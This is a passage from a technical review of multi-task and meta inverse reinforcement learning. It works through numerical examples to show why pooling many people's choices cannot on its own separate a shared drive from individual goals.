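The learned start is worth 8 to 10 percentage points on the carrying tasks and 1 to 3 on navigation, where there was little room to improve. (The paper also reports an overall rate of 77.3% for MandRIL in the same houses. That is hard to square with 52.3% and 90.7%, which would give about 72% if weighted as in the other rows.)

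Surprisingly, starting from a network trained to fit all tasks at once (third row of the table) worked worse than starting from random parameters, even though such a network should contain whatever the tasks have in common. So a reward that suits the average task does not by itself explain the transfer.

### Why the starting point resembles a population mean

For simple models, a learned starting point θ is equivalent to the mean of a population distribution. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) shows this for model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the general algorithm that MandRIL adapts to IRL. A few gradient steps from θ improve the fit to new data but keep the parameters close to θ. In linear regression, k steps from θ give exactly the most probable estimate under a normal prior centred on θ. The step size, the number of steps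 and the curvature of the loss determine the width of that prior. Choosing θ so that the adapted models fit well is then a form of empirical Bayes.

For example, the worker who picked the untried option in 16 of 20 choices had an estimate of 1.39 from those choices alone, and of 2.28 after they were combined with a population mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If gradient descent starts at 3 and the loss is treated as quadratic with its minimum at 1.39, a step that covers 44% of the distance also gives 2.28. A second step of the same relative size gives 1.88, the same estimate the hierarchical model would have given with a population standard deviation of 0.84. After twenty steps the estimate is 1.39, and the starting point no longer affects it.

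If every worker's loss has the same curvature, the best starting point for such a step is the average preference in the workforce. So in this example, θ is the population mean.

MAML matches the hierarchical model less closely when the amount of data varies. Its loss is an average over observations, so a fixed step covers about the same fraction of the distance whether the worker has made 20 choices or 2,000. The hierarchical model's estimate moved to 1.41 with 2,000 choices because the model gives the data more weight when there are more of them. To imitate that, a MAML user would have to take more steps for workers with longer records.

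Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the mean into the loss directly. They fit separate reward weights θ_i for each task and add the penalty

½ λ ‖θ_i − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ is the mean of the current estimates. This corresponds to a normal population distribution around θ̄, and a larger λ means a narrower one. Their test was a nine-by-nine grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Three simulated agents had the same preferences about the first three. Agent A liked silver and was indifferent to gold, agent B was the reverse, and agent A+B liked both.

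With 1,000 trajectories from each of the other two agents, the method needed only two from the target agent to find a nearly optimal policy in all five runs. IRL using only the target agent's trajectories needed at least 50, even in its best run. No method worked for A or B without trajectories from the target, so the population data provided most of the information but not what distinguished A from B.

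This grid also shows why the mean isn't necessarily a shared drive. If liking something is worth 1 and indifference 0, the mean reward across the three agents is two-thirds for gold and two-thirds for silver, which matches none of their actual preferences. The mean also includes the preferences about dirt, grass and lava that all three agents share, but θ̄ alone doesn't show which preferences are shared.

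Looking for rewards that hardly vary between agents would work in this grid, but it would fail in the workplace example because a bonus open to everyone would vary as little as shared curiosity.

The data do not determine the whole prior, because Gleave and Habryka chose λ, which sets how strongly the population influences each agent's estimate, themselves. They tried three values and used 0.1. With few trajectories, results varied widely between runs when λ was 0.01, because the population had too little influence, and when it was 1, apparently because the other agents had too much. All three values worked well with 20 trajectories, so the choice matters most when data are scarce, which is when people want to pool data.

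For deep networks, even the comparison with a mean is rough, and Xu and colleagues call the normal prior a "coarse approximation" there. Before adapting, their starting network succeeded at only about a third of navigation tasks and one in twenty carrying tasks (last row of their table). It may still have learned a shared part, because a reward that only penalized obstacles would not lead a robot to fetch a cup either. A direct test would check whether the starting network for the map game already gives dirt a higher reward than grass. Success rates on complete tasks don't show this, and the training objective does not favor storing a shared preference in a form that anyone could read off.

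### Describing the task with a context

MandRIL requires a model of how actions change the state and has to compute a soft-optimal policy repeatedly, which is impractical for most robots. Gleave and Habryka therefore also tried learning a starting point for adversarial IRL, the method MSRD uses, which trains an imitator against a classifier. After the network adapted to each task, they moved the starting network part of the way towards the adapted one, so it followed a running average of the adapted networks.

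They tested this on a simulated car in a valley with a flag on each side, one to reach and one to avoid. It worked when the flag to reach was always on the same side. It failed when the side changed from episode to episode, because adversarial IRL could not reliably learn even one such task from 100 demonstrations, some going left and some right.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) keeps the adversarial training but adds a context variable m that describes the task. In its method, PEMIRL, one network infers m from a demonstration τ, and another computes the reward f(s,a,m). In a maze, m could represent the location of the goal. The demonstrations don't have to be labeled or grouped by task.

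The reward network could learn a single compromise reward across all contexts, without using m. PEMIRL prevents this by rewarding mutual information between the context m and behaviour. During training, the imitator acts on f with a particular m, and the first network infers m from the imitator's behaviour. If it cannot recover m, f does not depend enough on m, and training changes both networks to make recovery easier.

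Yu and colleagues tested the learned rewards by changing the environment after a single demonstration of a new task. In the maze, they moved a barrier from the left side to the right, so the demonstrated route now ran into it. Maze scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. An agent trained on PEMIRL's reward in the new maze scored −9.0, against −5.4 for an expert given the true reward. Policies that copied the demonstrator scored about −29, as did an agent trained with ordinary adversarial IRL, which had learned what Yu and colleagues call an "average" reward over tasks. They also disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. There, an agent trained on PEMIRL's reward scored 153, against the expert's 331, and every alternative scored below zero.

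These are good results for inferring a total reward, including one that still applies when the environment changes, but f has no separate term for what the tasks share. An analyst could pick a reference context m₀, call f(s,a,m₀) the shared drive, and call f(s,a,m) − f(s,a,m₀) the individual goal. Every choice of m₀ gives a different shared drive but the same behaviour, and m₀ has no natural value, because m gets its meaning from training that makes the two networks consistent with each other.

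Later researchers have extended this approach to tasks made up of several skills, and others have relaxed its practical requirements. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, point out that meta-IRL typically needs access to the environments of all its training tasks. Someone may have recordings of robots cleaning many homes but no way to recreate the homes. Their method needs only the recordings, a few demonstrations of the new task, and practice in the new environment. It uses the reward

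R(s,a,s′) = d(s,a) + λ [p(s) − p(s′)]

Here d is a classifier trained on all the recordings to judge whether an action looks like expert behaviour for the task in a given demonstration. The function p estimates how many steps the agent is from the states that experts visit. The second term therefore rewards the agent for returning to those states when it strays. On navigation, block stacking and robot manipulation, the method's average success rate was 81.2%, 24.7 percentage points higher than the best alternative for each task.

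In what Liu and Zhang call a decomposition of the reward, both parts describe the task at hand, so neither is a drive in the sense of D. The first term describes expert behaviour, and the second describes how to return to it. With a discount factor of 1, the second term is potential shaping, which helps the agent learn without changing the optimal behaviour, so it cannot be inferred from records of that behaviour.

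### Shared components with personal weights

A more explicit way to learn what people share is to look for a few components that can be combined to form everyone's preferences. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does this for people who have different rewards but share an environment. Its example is predicting how commuters will reroute after a city closes a train line. The commuters differ in how much they care about speed, cost and crowding, and each has been seen on only a few routes.

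The method begins with choices rather than rewards. For N people, it makes a table Θ with a row for each person and a column for each combination of state and action. An entry is the log-odds of choosing that action over a reference action in the same state. The method assumes that this table has low rank, meaning that

Θ_i(s,a) = W_i1 φ_1(s,a) + … + W_ik φ_k(s,a)

The k functions φ_j are the same for everybody, and W_ij are person i's weights on them. The algorithm finds both by maximising the probability of all the recorded choices, minus a penalty on the sum of their squares. Nobody has to specify in advance what the functions represent.

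When each person's preferences are modeled as a weighted sum of shared components, one person's data can fill gaps in another's. Suppose there are two components, and the fit has found weights of (1, 0) for Ann, (0, 1) for Ben and (1, 1) for Cara. In a state that Cara has never visited, Ann prefers some option by 2 in log-odds and Ben prefers it by 1, so Cara should prefer it by 3. If Ann were the only person observed in that state, the second component would be unknown there, and so would Ben's and Cara's preferences.

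Tran and colleagues turn this into a coverage condition. The people who visit a state must together have weights that span all k components, and each person must be observed in enough different states to determine their weights. More precisely, any error that the low-rank assumption allows must change the predicted choices somewhere in the data. More visits cannot make up for a lack of variety, since a thousand visits by people exactly like Ann reveal nothing about the second component.

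They tested this by deleting the observations that contributed most to one component in certain states. The error in that component grew with the number of deletions. Deleting the same number of observations without targeting the component increased the error much less.

The second stage turns choices into rewards. As the recipe of Cao and colleagues showed, a policy fits many rewards, one for each function v over the states. Tran and colleagues select one by requiring that, for every person i and every state s,

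Σ_a μ(a|s) r_i(s,a) = g(s)

where the modeller chooses the weights μ and the function g. With this normalisation, there is exactly one reward for each policy, and the calculation that finds it is linear apart from a fixed offset. The method can therefore carry out the expensive part once for each component and combine the results with each person's weights. It does not have to repeat it for every person. This involves a shortcut, because turning log-odds into log-probabilities adds a term that is not of low rank, and the method leaves that term out. The theory covers the exact calculation, the experiments use the shortcut, and a comparison found that it made little or no difference to the rewards.

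Tran and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, unlimited data are enough to recover every person's reward, even in states that person never visited. With n observations, the bound on the error falls roughly as √(k/n), and it grows as coverage gets worse.

The method was tested in three simulated settings: collecting coloured objects in a building with four rooms, driving on a motorway, and choosing items from a recommender system whose users tire of a topic after several clicks. The table gives correlations between inferred and true rewards in states the person had not visited, with 128 people and 500 decisions per person. The mixture method sorts people into four types.

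| Setting | Low-rank method | Each person separately | Mixture of types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommender | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Pooling helped even more with less data. With 100 decisions per driver on the motorway, the low-rank method still had a correlation of 0.84, compared with −0.10 for separate estimates. With 10,000 decisions per driver, in a smaller group, separate estimates came close to the low-rank ones. Separate estimates did not come close in the other two settings, because more data from the same person kept covering the same states.

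To test transfer, Tran and colleagues made the recommender show users less of their favourite topic, which pushed them towards items they had rarely considered. The low-rank method's rewards gave the best policies at every level of this change. Its performance did not decline significantly as users spent more time in states they had not visited before. The performance of two methods that estimate each reward without the low-rank structure fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10% of time spent in such states. Tran and colleagues tested transfer only on the recommender because changes to the other settings did not move people far enough from familiar states.

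The low-rank method's computing time grew as N to the power 0.21, where N is the number of people, so going from 8 people to 128 multiplied it by about 1.8. The time for separate estimates grew roughly in proportion to N. With 128 people, the low-rank method was 4 to 13 times as fast as the separate method that uses the same reward calculation.

The evidence for borrowing information across people is stronger here than in most of the earlier work, because the tests check both the rewards and the resulting behaviour. But the setting was favourable, because the simulated people's rewards were weighted sums of four features and the method used four components. Tran and colleagues note that they have not yet validated the method on real behaviour.

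### What the normalisation decides

The normalisation fixes a weighted average of each person's reward before any data are observed. In the experiments, μ was uniform and g was zero, so each person's rewards averaged zero over the available actions in every state. Tran and colleagues normalised the true rewards the same way before comparing them with the estimates, so their correlations cannot show whether the convention suits real people.

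This convention gives an exploration premium of 3.53 in the two-state workplace, compared with 3, 0 and 5.12 under the earlier conventions. It also sets both rewards in the state *informed* to zero. One of the earlier rewards explained exploration by rewarding the person for being informed, whatever they did in that state. A normalisation with g = 0 rules out that explanation, so the reward for exploring has to account for the behaviour instead. If curiosity is partly the pleasure of knowing things, this convention assigns that pleasure to the act of finding out.

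Tran and colleagues treat the normalisation as an assumption about the true rewards because predictions for a new environment can depend on it. They list relaxing this assumption as future work.

### The same rewards from different components

Even if the normalisation is right, the components are not unique. Suppose two actions have no effect on what comes later, and Ann and Ben have the following rewards for them, each relative to doing nothing.

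| | Trying something new | Doing what colleagues praise |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 |

One way to build this table is to combine the components (2, 2) and (1, −1), where the first number is the reward for novelty and the second the reward for praise. Ann's weights are 2 and 1, which gives 2 × (2, 2) + 1 × (1, −1) = (5, 3). Ben's are 2 and −1, which gives (3, 5). On this account, Ann and Ben share an equally strong drive that rewards novelty and praise equally. They differ in their weights on the second component, which push Ann towards novelty and Ben towards praise.

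We can replace the two components with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and transform each person's weights the same way. This is a rotation by 45 degrees, with one axis reversed.

| | First component | Second component | Ann's weights | Ben's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | 2 and 1 | 2 and −1 |
| Rotated | (2.12, 0.71) | (0.71, 2.12) | 2.12 and 0.71 | 0.71 and 2.12 |

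The rotated components give exactly the same rewards. For Ann, 2.12 × (2.12, 0.71) + 0.71 × (0.71, 2.12) is again (5, 3). But one component is now mostly about novelty and the other mostly about praise, and neither is equally strong in Ann and Ben. An analyst who saw the original components would report a common drive, but would report two drives that vary from person to person after seeing the rotated ones.

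No amount of data can distinguish these versions, because both predict the same choices. The penalty can't distinguish them either, because the squares of the components and weights add up to 20 in both cases, as they would after a rotation by any other angle. The same holds for the log-odds in Tran and colleagues' method, where rotating the φ_j also rotates the component rewards calculated from them. This doesn't affect the method's predictions, which use only the product of weights and components, and Tran and colleagues don't claim that the components are drives.

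Besides each person's total reward, a low-rank fit shows how many independent ways people's preferences vary, and it can show whether some combination of components has the same weight for everyone. Such a combination always exists with two people and two components, but finding one with 128 people and four components would be informative. It could come from curiosity that was equally strong in everyone, or from a bonus that applied to all staff. The combination would also not be unique, because part of the remaining components could be added to it and subtracted from everyone's individual part. The fit would therefore show that these people have something in common, but not how much of it is curiosity.

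## The argument that pooling only returns the modeller's assumptions

Suppose an observer knows every person's total reward R_i exactly, for every action in every state, with no ambiguity from potential shaping, and that R_i = D + G_i is true of everyone. No real study will have data this good, but supposing it removes sampling error, the obvious reason why a study of many people might misjudge their curiosity. The case against pooling is that even this observer could not work out D, so any value an algorithm reports for it must depend on what the modeller assumed.

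### Every new person adds as many unknowns as facts

The proof is short. Take any split of the rewards into D and G_1, …, G_N that is consistent with what the observer knows. Choose any function c(s,a) and set

D′ = D + c and G′_i = G_i − c for every person i

Then D′ + G′_i = D + G_i = R_i for everyone. A person's policy depends only on their total reward, so both splits imply the same policies and give every possible record of choices the same probability. This is the shift ambiguity, and it holds for any number of people and any amount of data on each.

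There are no other ambiguities in this best case. If two splits give everyone the same total, then D′ − D = G_i − G′_i for every i. The left-hand side does not depend on i, so both sides equal a single function c. This function remains unknown however many people the observer studies. Counting gives the same result. With n states and k actions, N people supply N × n × k known numbers, but the split has (N + 1) × n × k unknown ones. Each new person adds n × k of each, so the gap stays at n × k.

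Some quantities can be identified despite the ambiguity because they have the same value in every split that fits. Van der Laan and colleagues give an example for potential shaping, which changes the values of any two policies by the same amount, so the difference between those values is still identified. In the split, c cancels from the difference between two people's goals, G_i − G_j. The observer can therefore learn that Ben's goals favour the new supplier by 1 more than Ann's do, but not whether either person's goals favour it at all. The drive, the average goal and the drive's share of the total all change with c.

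Restricting the signs of the two parts narrows the range. Suppose curiosity cannot be negative and nobody's goals discourage trying the new supplier. If three workers have total preferences of 2, 3 and 4, the drive must lie between 0 and 2, because a larger drive would make the first worker's goal negative. Adding a fourth worker with a total of 0.5 would lower the upper limit to 0.5. Pooling therefore tells us something about the drive, but adding workers can only lower its maximum and never raise its minimum above 0, so the data cannot rule out a complete lack of curiosity. If any worker prefers the familiar supplier, no split satisfies the restriction, because that worker's total is negative.

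### What a prior contributes

A Bayesian analysis gives an answer even without such restrictions. In the supplier example, the population mean is 3. Write Ḡ for the average goal in the population, so that D + Ḡ = 3, and suppose a modeller gives D and Ḡ independent normal priors with mean 0. If the prior standard deviation is 1 for the drive and 0.1 for the average goal, the posterior mean of the drive is

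3 × 1² / (1² + 0.1²) = 2.97

A second modeller swaps the two standard deviations and gets 3 × 0.1² / (0.1² + 1²) = 0.03. One modeller reports that the preference is almost all curiosity and the other that it is almost all bonus, yet both estimates look precise because each has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.1.

Observing more people would not settle the disagreement. The table assumes that the observer knows each worker's total exactly, that these totals vary around the population mean with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the sample mean is 3.

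| Workers | Posterior s.d. of the population mean | Posterior s.d. of the drive, first modeller | Posterior s.d. of the drive, second modeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The uncertainty about the population mean keeps shrinking, but the uncertainty about the drive stops shrinking at 0.0995, a limit that depends only on the two prior standard deviations.

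Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, describes the general situation. A Bayesian can always analyse an unidentified model by putting a proper prior on all its parameters, but there is "no Bayesian free lunch". The price is that the data are uninformative about some quantities, whose distributions are the same before and after the analysis. For the first modeller, one such quantity is D − 100Ḡ. It has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10.05 under the prior, and exactly the same mean and standard deviation once the population mean is known. The posterior mean of the drive is then the solution of two equations:

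D + Ḡ = 3 (from the data)

D − 100Ḡ = 0 (from the prior)

For the second modeller, the other equation is 100D − Ḡ = 0. If a modeller makes both priors vaguer in the same proportion, the equation does not change. With prior standard deviations of 10 and 1, the first modeller's estimate is still 2.97, but its standard deviation rises to 0.995.

The same reasoning applies to priors of any shape. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, separates the features of a model that determine the distribution of the data from the target the researcher wants to know. With unlimited data, the researcher learns those features exactly, and the posterior distribution of the target becomes its prior distribution conditional on their values. In the example, the feature is the population mean, so the limit is the modeller's prior belief about curiosity in workforces with a mean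 of 3.

Statisticians have long disagreed about how much this matters, as San Martín and González (2010) recount in *Bayesian identifiability*. Lindley wrote in 1971 that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", while Kadane held that identification is a property of the likelihood and is therefore the same for Bayesians and non-Bayesians. Part of the dispute is over what "identified" means. *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014), a blog post, says that in the broadest sense a Bayesian model is identified if its posterior is a proper probability distribution. Both modellers' estimates of the drive meet that standard, but not the stricter one needed to measure curiosity, which is that unlimited data should determine the answer.

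### Why comparing the posterior with the prior can mislead

Comparing the posterior with the prior can make the data seem more informative about the drive than they were. The first modeller's estimate of the drive moved from 0 to 2.97, and its standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.1. But the data revealed only the sum of the drive and the average goal, so this estimate depended on the modeller's prior assumption that the average goal was close to zero.

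Koop, Pesaran and Smith (2011), in *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models*, show that this problem also affects economics. DSGE models describe how output, inflation and interest rates evolve together, and have so many interacting parameters that it is often unclear which ones the data can determine. Koop and his co-authors simulated a small model in which one parameter, the discount factor, has no effect on the observable data. When its prior was independent of the other parameters, its variance still fell from 1 to 0.41 after 10,000 observations, because the model permits only certain combinations of parameter values. When they made its prior correlate with that of an identified parameter, the posterior variance fell to 0.13. A researcher who looked only at the change from prior to posterior could believe she has estimated the parameter when she "is really simply reproducing her prior".

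They recommend simulating larger and larger datasets from the model instead. The precision of an identified parameter (one divided by its variance) eventually grows in proportion to the amount of data, while that of an unidentified one grows more slowly or stops growing. The first modeller's drive fails this test because its standard deviation is the same with a million workers as with 10,000. The test requires no real data, so anyone proposing a hierarchical model with a separate shared term could run it before recruiting participants.

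A prior can still be useful. Gustafson studied a medical trial in which some people refuse the treatment whatever group they are in and others always obtain it. Nobody observes how the refusers would have responded to treatment, so even unlimited data only confine the average effect to an interval. He asked whether the prior helps locate the effect within that interval. When he drew the true values from the same distribution as the prior, the posterior density at the true effect was typically about 10 to 15% higher than with two cruder ways of spreading the probability over the interval. The posterior still did better than an even spread when he drew the true values from a very different distribution, in which people who ignored their assignment were usually much rarer.

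So a prior can improve an estimate if it describes the world reasonably well. If a modeller had good evidence from elsewhere that bonuses at this kind of firm rarely shift preferences by more than 0.1, they would be right to conclude that the drive is close to 3. That conclusion would depend on the evidence about bonuses as much as on the workers' choices, and surveying more workers would not make up for poor evidence about bonuses.

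### Penalties that choose an average

Methods without an explicit prior usually have a penalty that acts as one. Suppose five workers have known total preferences of 2, 2, 2, 7 and −1. An algorithm divides each total into a shared part and an individual part, and is penalised for large individual parts. The table shows the split with the lowest penalty under three rules.

| Penalty on the individual parts | Shared part | Individual parts |
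|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 2.4 | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, 4.6, −3.4 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 5, −3 |
| Largest absolute value | 3 | −1, −1, −1, 4, −4 |

The three rules set the shared part to the mean, the median and the midpoint between the extremes. All three splits reproduce every worker's total, so testing predictions cannot show which is right. If a million workers had these preferences in the same proportions, the shared parts would still be 2.4, 2 and 3.

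Reducing the penalty does not reduce its influence either. Every split fits equally well in this best case, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and a tiny penalty selects the same split as a large one. Chen and colleagues penalise the unsquared size of each demonstrator's individual reward, so if their networks fitted every total perfectly, their shared reward would be a kind of median that gives more weight to strategies that visit a state more often.

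Each penalty corresponds to a belief about how individual goals are distributed. Penalising squares corresponds to a normal distribution centred on zero, and penalising absolute values to a Laplace distribution centred on zero, which has a sharper peak and allows more extreme goals. If the totals were 2, 3 and 4, all three rules would give a shared drive of 3, but their agreement would not confirm that value, because all three assume that goals are centred on zero. A modeller who knew that each of the five workers got a bonus worth 1 would do better to penalise (G_i − 1)², which gives a shared part of 1.4 instead of 2.4. Penalising only the shared part would make it 0.

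### Defining the drive as the average

One way to defend pooling is to accept that the split needs a convention and define the drive, D, as the population mean. D is then identified by definition. The population mean is also the right quantity for a manager who wants to predict what a new employee will do under the current bonus scheme.

The population mean is less suitable as a measure of curiosity. If a bonus worth 1 to every worker ends and the mean falls from 3 to 2, then by this definition the shared drive has fallen by a third, although nobody has become less curious. The mean also changes when the firm hires people with different goals.

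This observer can identify even the mean only because it knows each R_i exactly. For an observer who sees only choices, the mean would depend on the normalisation, which could put the exploration premium in the two-state workplace anywhere from 0 to 5.12.

### If most people have no goal at a given state

A more substantial reply is that goals are sparse. A person usually cares about only a few things at a time, so perhaps most people have no relevant individual goal in any given state. If, for each state and action, more than half of the population has G_i(s,a) = 0, the exact rewards do identify the drive.

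To see why, suppose that D and D + c both satisfy the assumption. More than half of the people have a goal of zero under the first split, and those same people have a goal of −c under the second. Wherever c is not zero, more than half would then have a non-zero goal, which contradicts the assumption, so c must be zero everywhere. For the five workers, the drive is therefore 2, the total that three of them share, and minimising the penalty on absolute values would give the same answer.

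The assumption is partly testable because it implies that more than half of the people have exactly the same total reward for each action in each state. It is false in the supplier example, where preferences vary smoothly with a standard deviation of 0.5 and no such majority exists. A weaker version, in which most goals are merely small, would place the drive only somewhere near the middle of the distribution.

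When a majority agree, the data cannot distinguish a shared drive from individual goals that happen to match. The three workers with a preference of 2 may all want the same bonus, which would violate the sparsity assumption but produce the same rewards. Assuming sparsity therefore works best where there is a separate reason to believe that people's goals rarely coincide.

Travel may be such a case. On most streets, few people have reached their destination, so if most of them dislike a steep street equally, that dislike is unlikely to be part of their individual goals. At work, by contrast, a sales target can affect nearly every decision everybody makes.

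Sparsity also has to hold in the reward, not just in behaviour. A traveller's destination affects the best turn on every street along the way, even if the only individual reward comes on arrival. Potential shaping can spread that reward over the earlier streets without changing the route. Goals that are zero in most states under one shaping convention can therefore be non-zero almost everywhere under another, so an observer cannot tell whether goals are sparse without settling the shaping for each person.

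### People-by-tasks tables

Observing the same people in several tasks seems to avoid the problem, since their curiosity should carry over between tasks. Suppose three workers each do three tasks, and the observer learns exactly how much each worker prefers the new option in each task.

| | New supplier | New software | New delivery route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 4 |
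| Cara | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The table has a simple structure. Ben's preference is always 1 above Ann's, and Cara's is always 1 below. We can write the preference of person i in task j as

R_ij = D + A_i + T_j

where A_i is what that person brings to every task and T_j is what that task offers to everyone. The individual goal is now A_i + T_j. Here are three accounts that fit all nine numbers.

| D | A_i for Ann, Ben and Cara | T_j for supplier, software and route |
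|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 0 |
| 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 5 | 0, 1, −1 | −1, −3, −2 |

In the first account, the workers are curious and the tasks differ slightly in what they reward. In the second, the workers have no shared curiosity, and every task rewards trying new things. In the third, the workers are very curious, but every task penalises change.

Adding any numbers a to every A_i and b to every T_j, then subtracting a + b from D, leaves the table unchanged. Adding more rows and columns therefore can't determine the level of the drive. The table does determine the differences between people and between tasks. Ben exceeds Ann by 1 on all three accounts, and the supplier exceeds the software by 2. The table can also show that the additive form is wrong. If Cara's preference for the new route had been 6, no choice of D, A_i and T_j would have fitted the table.

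The table helps explain why researchers using different methods give the constant part of a reward opposite names. Chen and colleagues observe many people doing one task, which is like having only one column. D + T_supplier stays the same down the supplier column, and they call this constant part the task. In repeated IRL, an observer follows one person through many tasks, which is like having only one row. D + A_Ann stays the same along Ann's row, and researchers call this constant part the person's intrinsic reward. Neither constant is D by itself. However, repeated IRL also assumes that the observer knows each task's reward, which would fix the values of T_j. The table alone cannot fix them.

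### Looking for the drive in individual differences

Statisticians often look for common causes in what varies together. If workers who like new suppliers also tend to like new software, something probably influences both preferences. But a drive that is equally strong in everyone cannot produce this pattern. In any situation s, the total is R_i(s) = D(s) + G_i(s), and D(s) is the same for every person, so for any two situations

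Cov[R_i(s), R_i(t)] = Cov[G_i(s), G_i(t)]

where the covariance is taken across people. Raising everybody's curiosity from 0 to 3 would raise all their preferences and leave every covariance as it was. The more evenly people share a drive, the less their differences reveal about it.

The patterns that covariances do detect may have little to do with a drive. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that travel choices can be correlated because routes share roads, because travellers differ in lasting ways, or because congestion makes one person's choice depend on another's. It warns that a neural network can predict well without identifying these sources. Similarly, colleagues' preferences might be correlated because they answer to the same manager.

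Perhaps curiosity is present in everyone but stronger in some people than in others. Write

R_i(s) = w_i D(s) + G_i(s)

where w_i is the strength of the drive in person i and D(s) is how much situation s engages it. Suppose that strength is independent of people's goals, and that a person's goals in different situations are uncorrelated. For two different situations, the covariance is then

Cov[R_i(s), R_i(t)] = Var(w) D(s) D(t)

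Under these assumptions, we can use the covariances to work out the drive's relative importance across situations, which we could not do from the population mean. Suppose the covariance is 0.5 between the new supplier and the new software, 0.5 between the supplier and the new route, and 0.25 between the software and the route. If we measure w in units of its standard deviation, then D(supplier)² = 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1, and the same calculation gives D² = 0.25 for each of the software and the route. We take the positive square roots, so the drive counts for 1 in the supplier decision and 0.5 in each of the others.

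They still leave the drive's average strength undetermined. Suppose the mean preferences for the supplier, the software and the route are 3, 2 and 2. If the average strength is 3, curiosity contributes 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and the average goals are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. If it is 4, curiosity contributes 4, 2 and 2, and the average goals are −1, 0 and 0. If it is 0, goals account for all of the mean preferences. Adding a constant to everyone's w_i and adjusting their goals to match does not change whether w_i and goals are independent, so even complete statistical independence cannot determine the average strength. Independence does reduce the unknown from a whole function to a single number, and one further piece of outside information would supply that number, such as a situation that engages the drive and in which goals are known to average zero.

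With three situations, the assumptions cannot really be tested, because the three covariances determine the three values of D(s). Four situations give six covariances for four unknowns, so the data could show that no single drive explains all six. But this test can miss the most plausible way for independence to fail.

### When people choose goals because of their drives

Curious people may look for jobs that reward exploration. In the table, Ann, Ben and Cara differ in curiosity. In one case, they choose their own jobs, and the more curious choose jobs with larger bonuses for trying new suppliers. In the other, a manager sets the bonuses so that everybody explores equally.

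| | Curiosity | Bonus in the job they choose | Total | Bonus set by the manager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cara | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

When the workers choose their jobs, their totals vary twice as much as their curiosity. A model that assumes independence attributes all of this common variation to the drive and overstates how much people differ in curiosity. Adding more situations would not reveal the mistake if similar bonuses accompany curiosity in all of them. The covariances would keep the same form, with D(s) + B(s) in place of D(s), where B(s) is the bonus that goes with each extra unit of curiosity.

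The manager's bonuses have the opposite effect: they make all three workers' totals equal. Each of the penalties discussed earlier would therefore give a shared drive of 3 and no individual goals, but the workers' curiosity actually averages 2, and Cara is three times as curious as Ann.

When people choose their own jobs, it is also unclear what to count as an effect of curiosity. If Cara took her job because she is curious, her bonus could count as one. Whether it should depends on what the estimate is for. A manager who wants to predict what she would do if the bonus ended tomorrow needs an estimate of her curiosity that excludes the bonus's effect. Predicting how a less curious person would have behaved over a whole career also requires considering which job that person would have chosen.

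### Being unsure about an assumption

A modeller can treat these assumptions as uncertain. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) considers asserting only that a restriction "perhaps" holds. In one example, it estimates HIV prevalence from incomplete data. If infected and uninfected people are equally likely to have missing results, the recorded results are enough to identify the prevalence. The paper compares estimates with and without this assumption, and combines them by Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its posterior probability.

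The same approach would suit the assumption that goals average zero. Suppose a modeller gives this assumption a probability of 50%, and otherwise gives the average goal a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In both cases, the drive has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the population mean is then found to be 3, the probability that goals average zero falls to 13%. This fall comes from the prior on the drive, which made a preference of 3 very unlikely unless goals contributed to it, and not from evidence about goals. If the prior standard deviation of the drive is 3 instead, the probability stays at 50%.

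Model averaging still has an advantage over assuming that goals average zero, because the final estimate includes the modeller's doubt about that assumption. In the first version, averaging the two estimates puts the drive at about 1.7, with a wide range around it. Finding out whether goals do average zero would require evidence about the goals themselves, such as which workers were eligible for the bonus.

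## Recovering the split by varying tasks, environments and partners

In the table of three workers and three tasks, the observer could not determine the level of the drive, partly because the reward for each task was unknown. Suppose the observer now knows from the firm's pay rules that trying a new supplier earns a bonus worth 1, trying new software costs 1, and trying a new delivery route earns nothing. Subtracting these rewards (1, −1 and 0) from Ann's preferences of 4, 2 and 3 leaves 3 in every task. Doing the same for Ben leaves 4, and for Cara 2.

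This excludes two of the three accounts that fitted the table, because they needed different task rewards. It also tests the model. If the pay rules had also included 1 for a new route, Ann's remainders would have been 3, 3 and 2, which a constant taste for novelty could not produce.

Varying the tasks might therefore separate shared drives from individual goals when adding more people does not. Each new person adds as many unknowns as facts, but a new task for the same person adds a record of choices and a reward that the observer may already know.

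### Tasks with known rewards

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a formal problem. One person does many tasks, and their total reward in each is

θ + R

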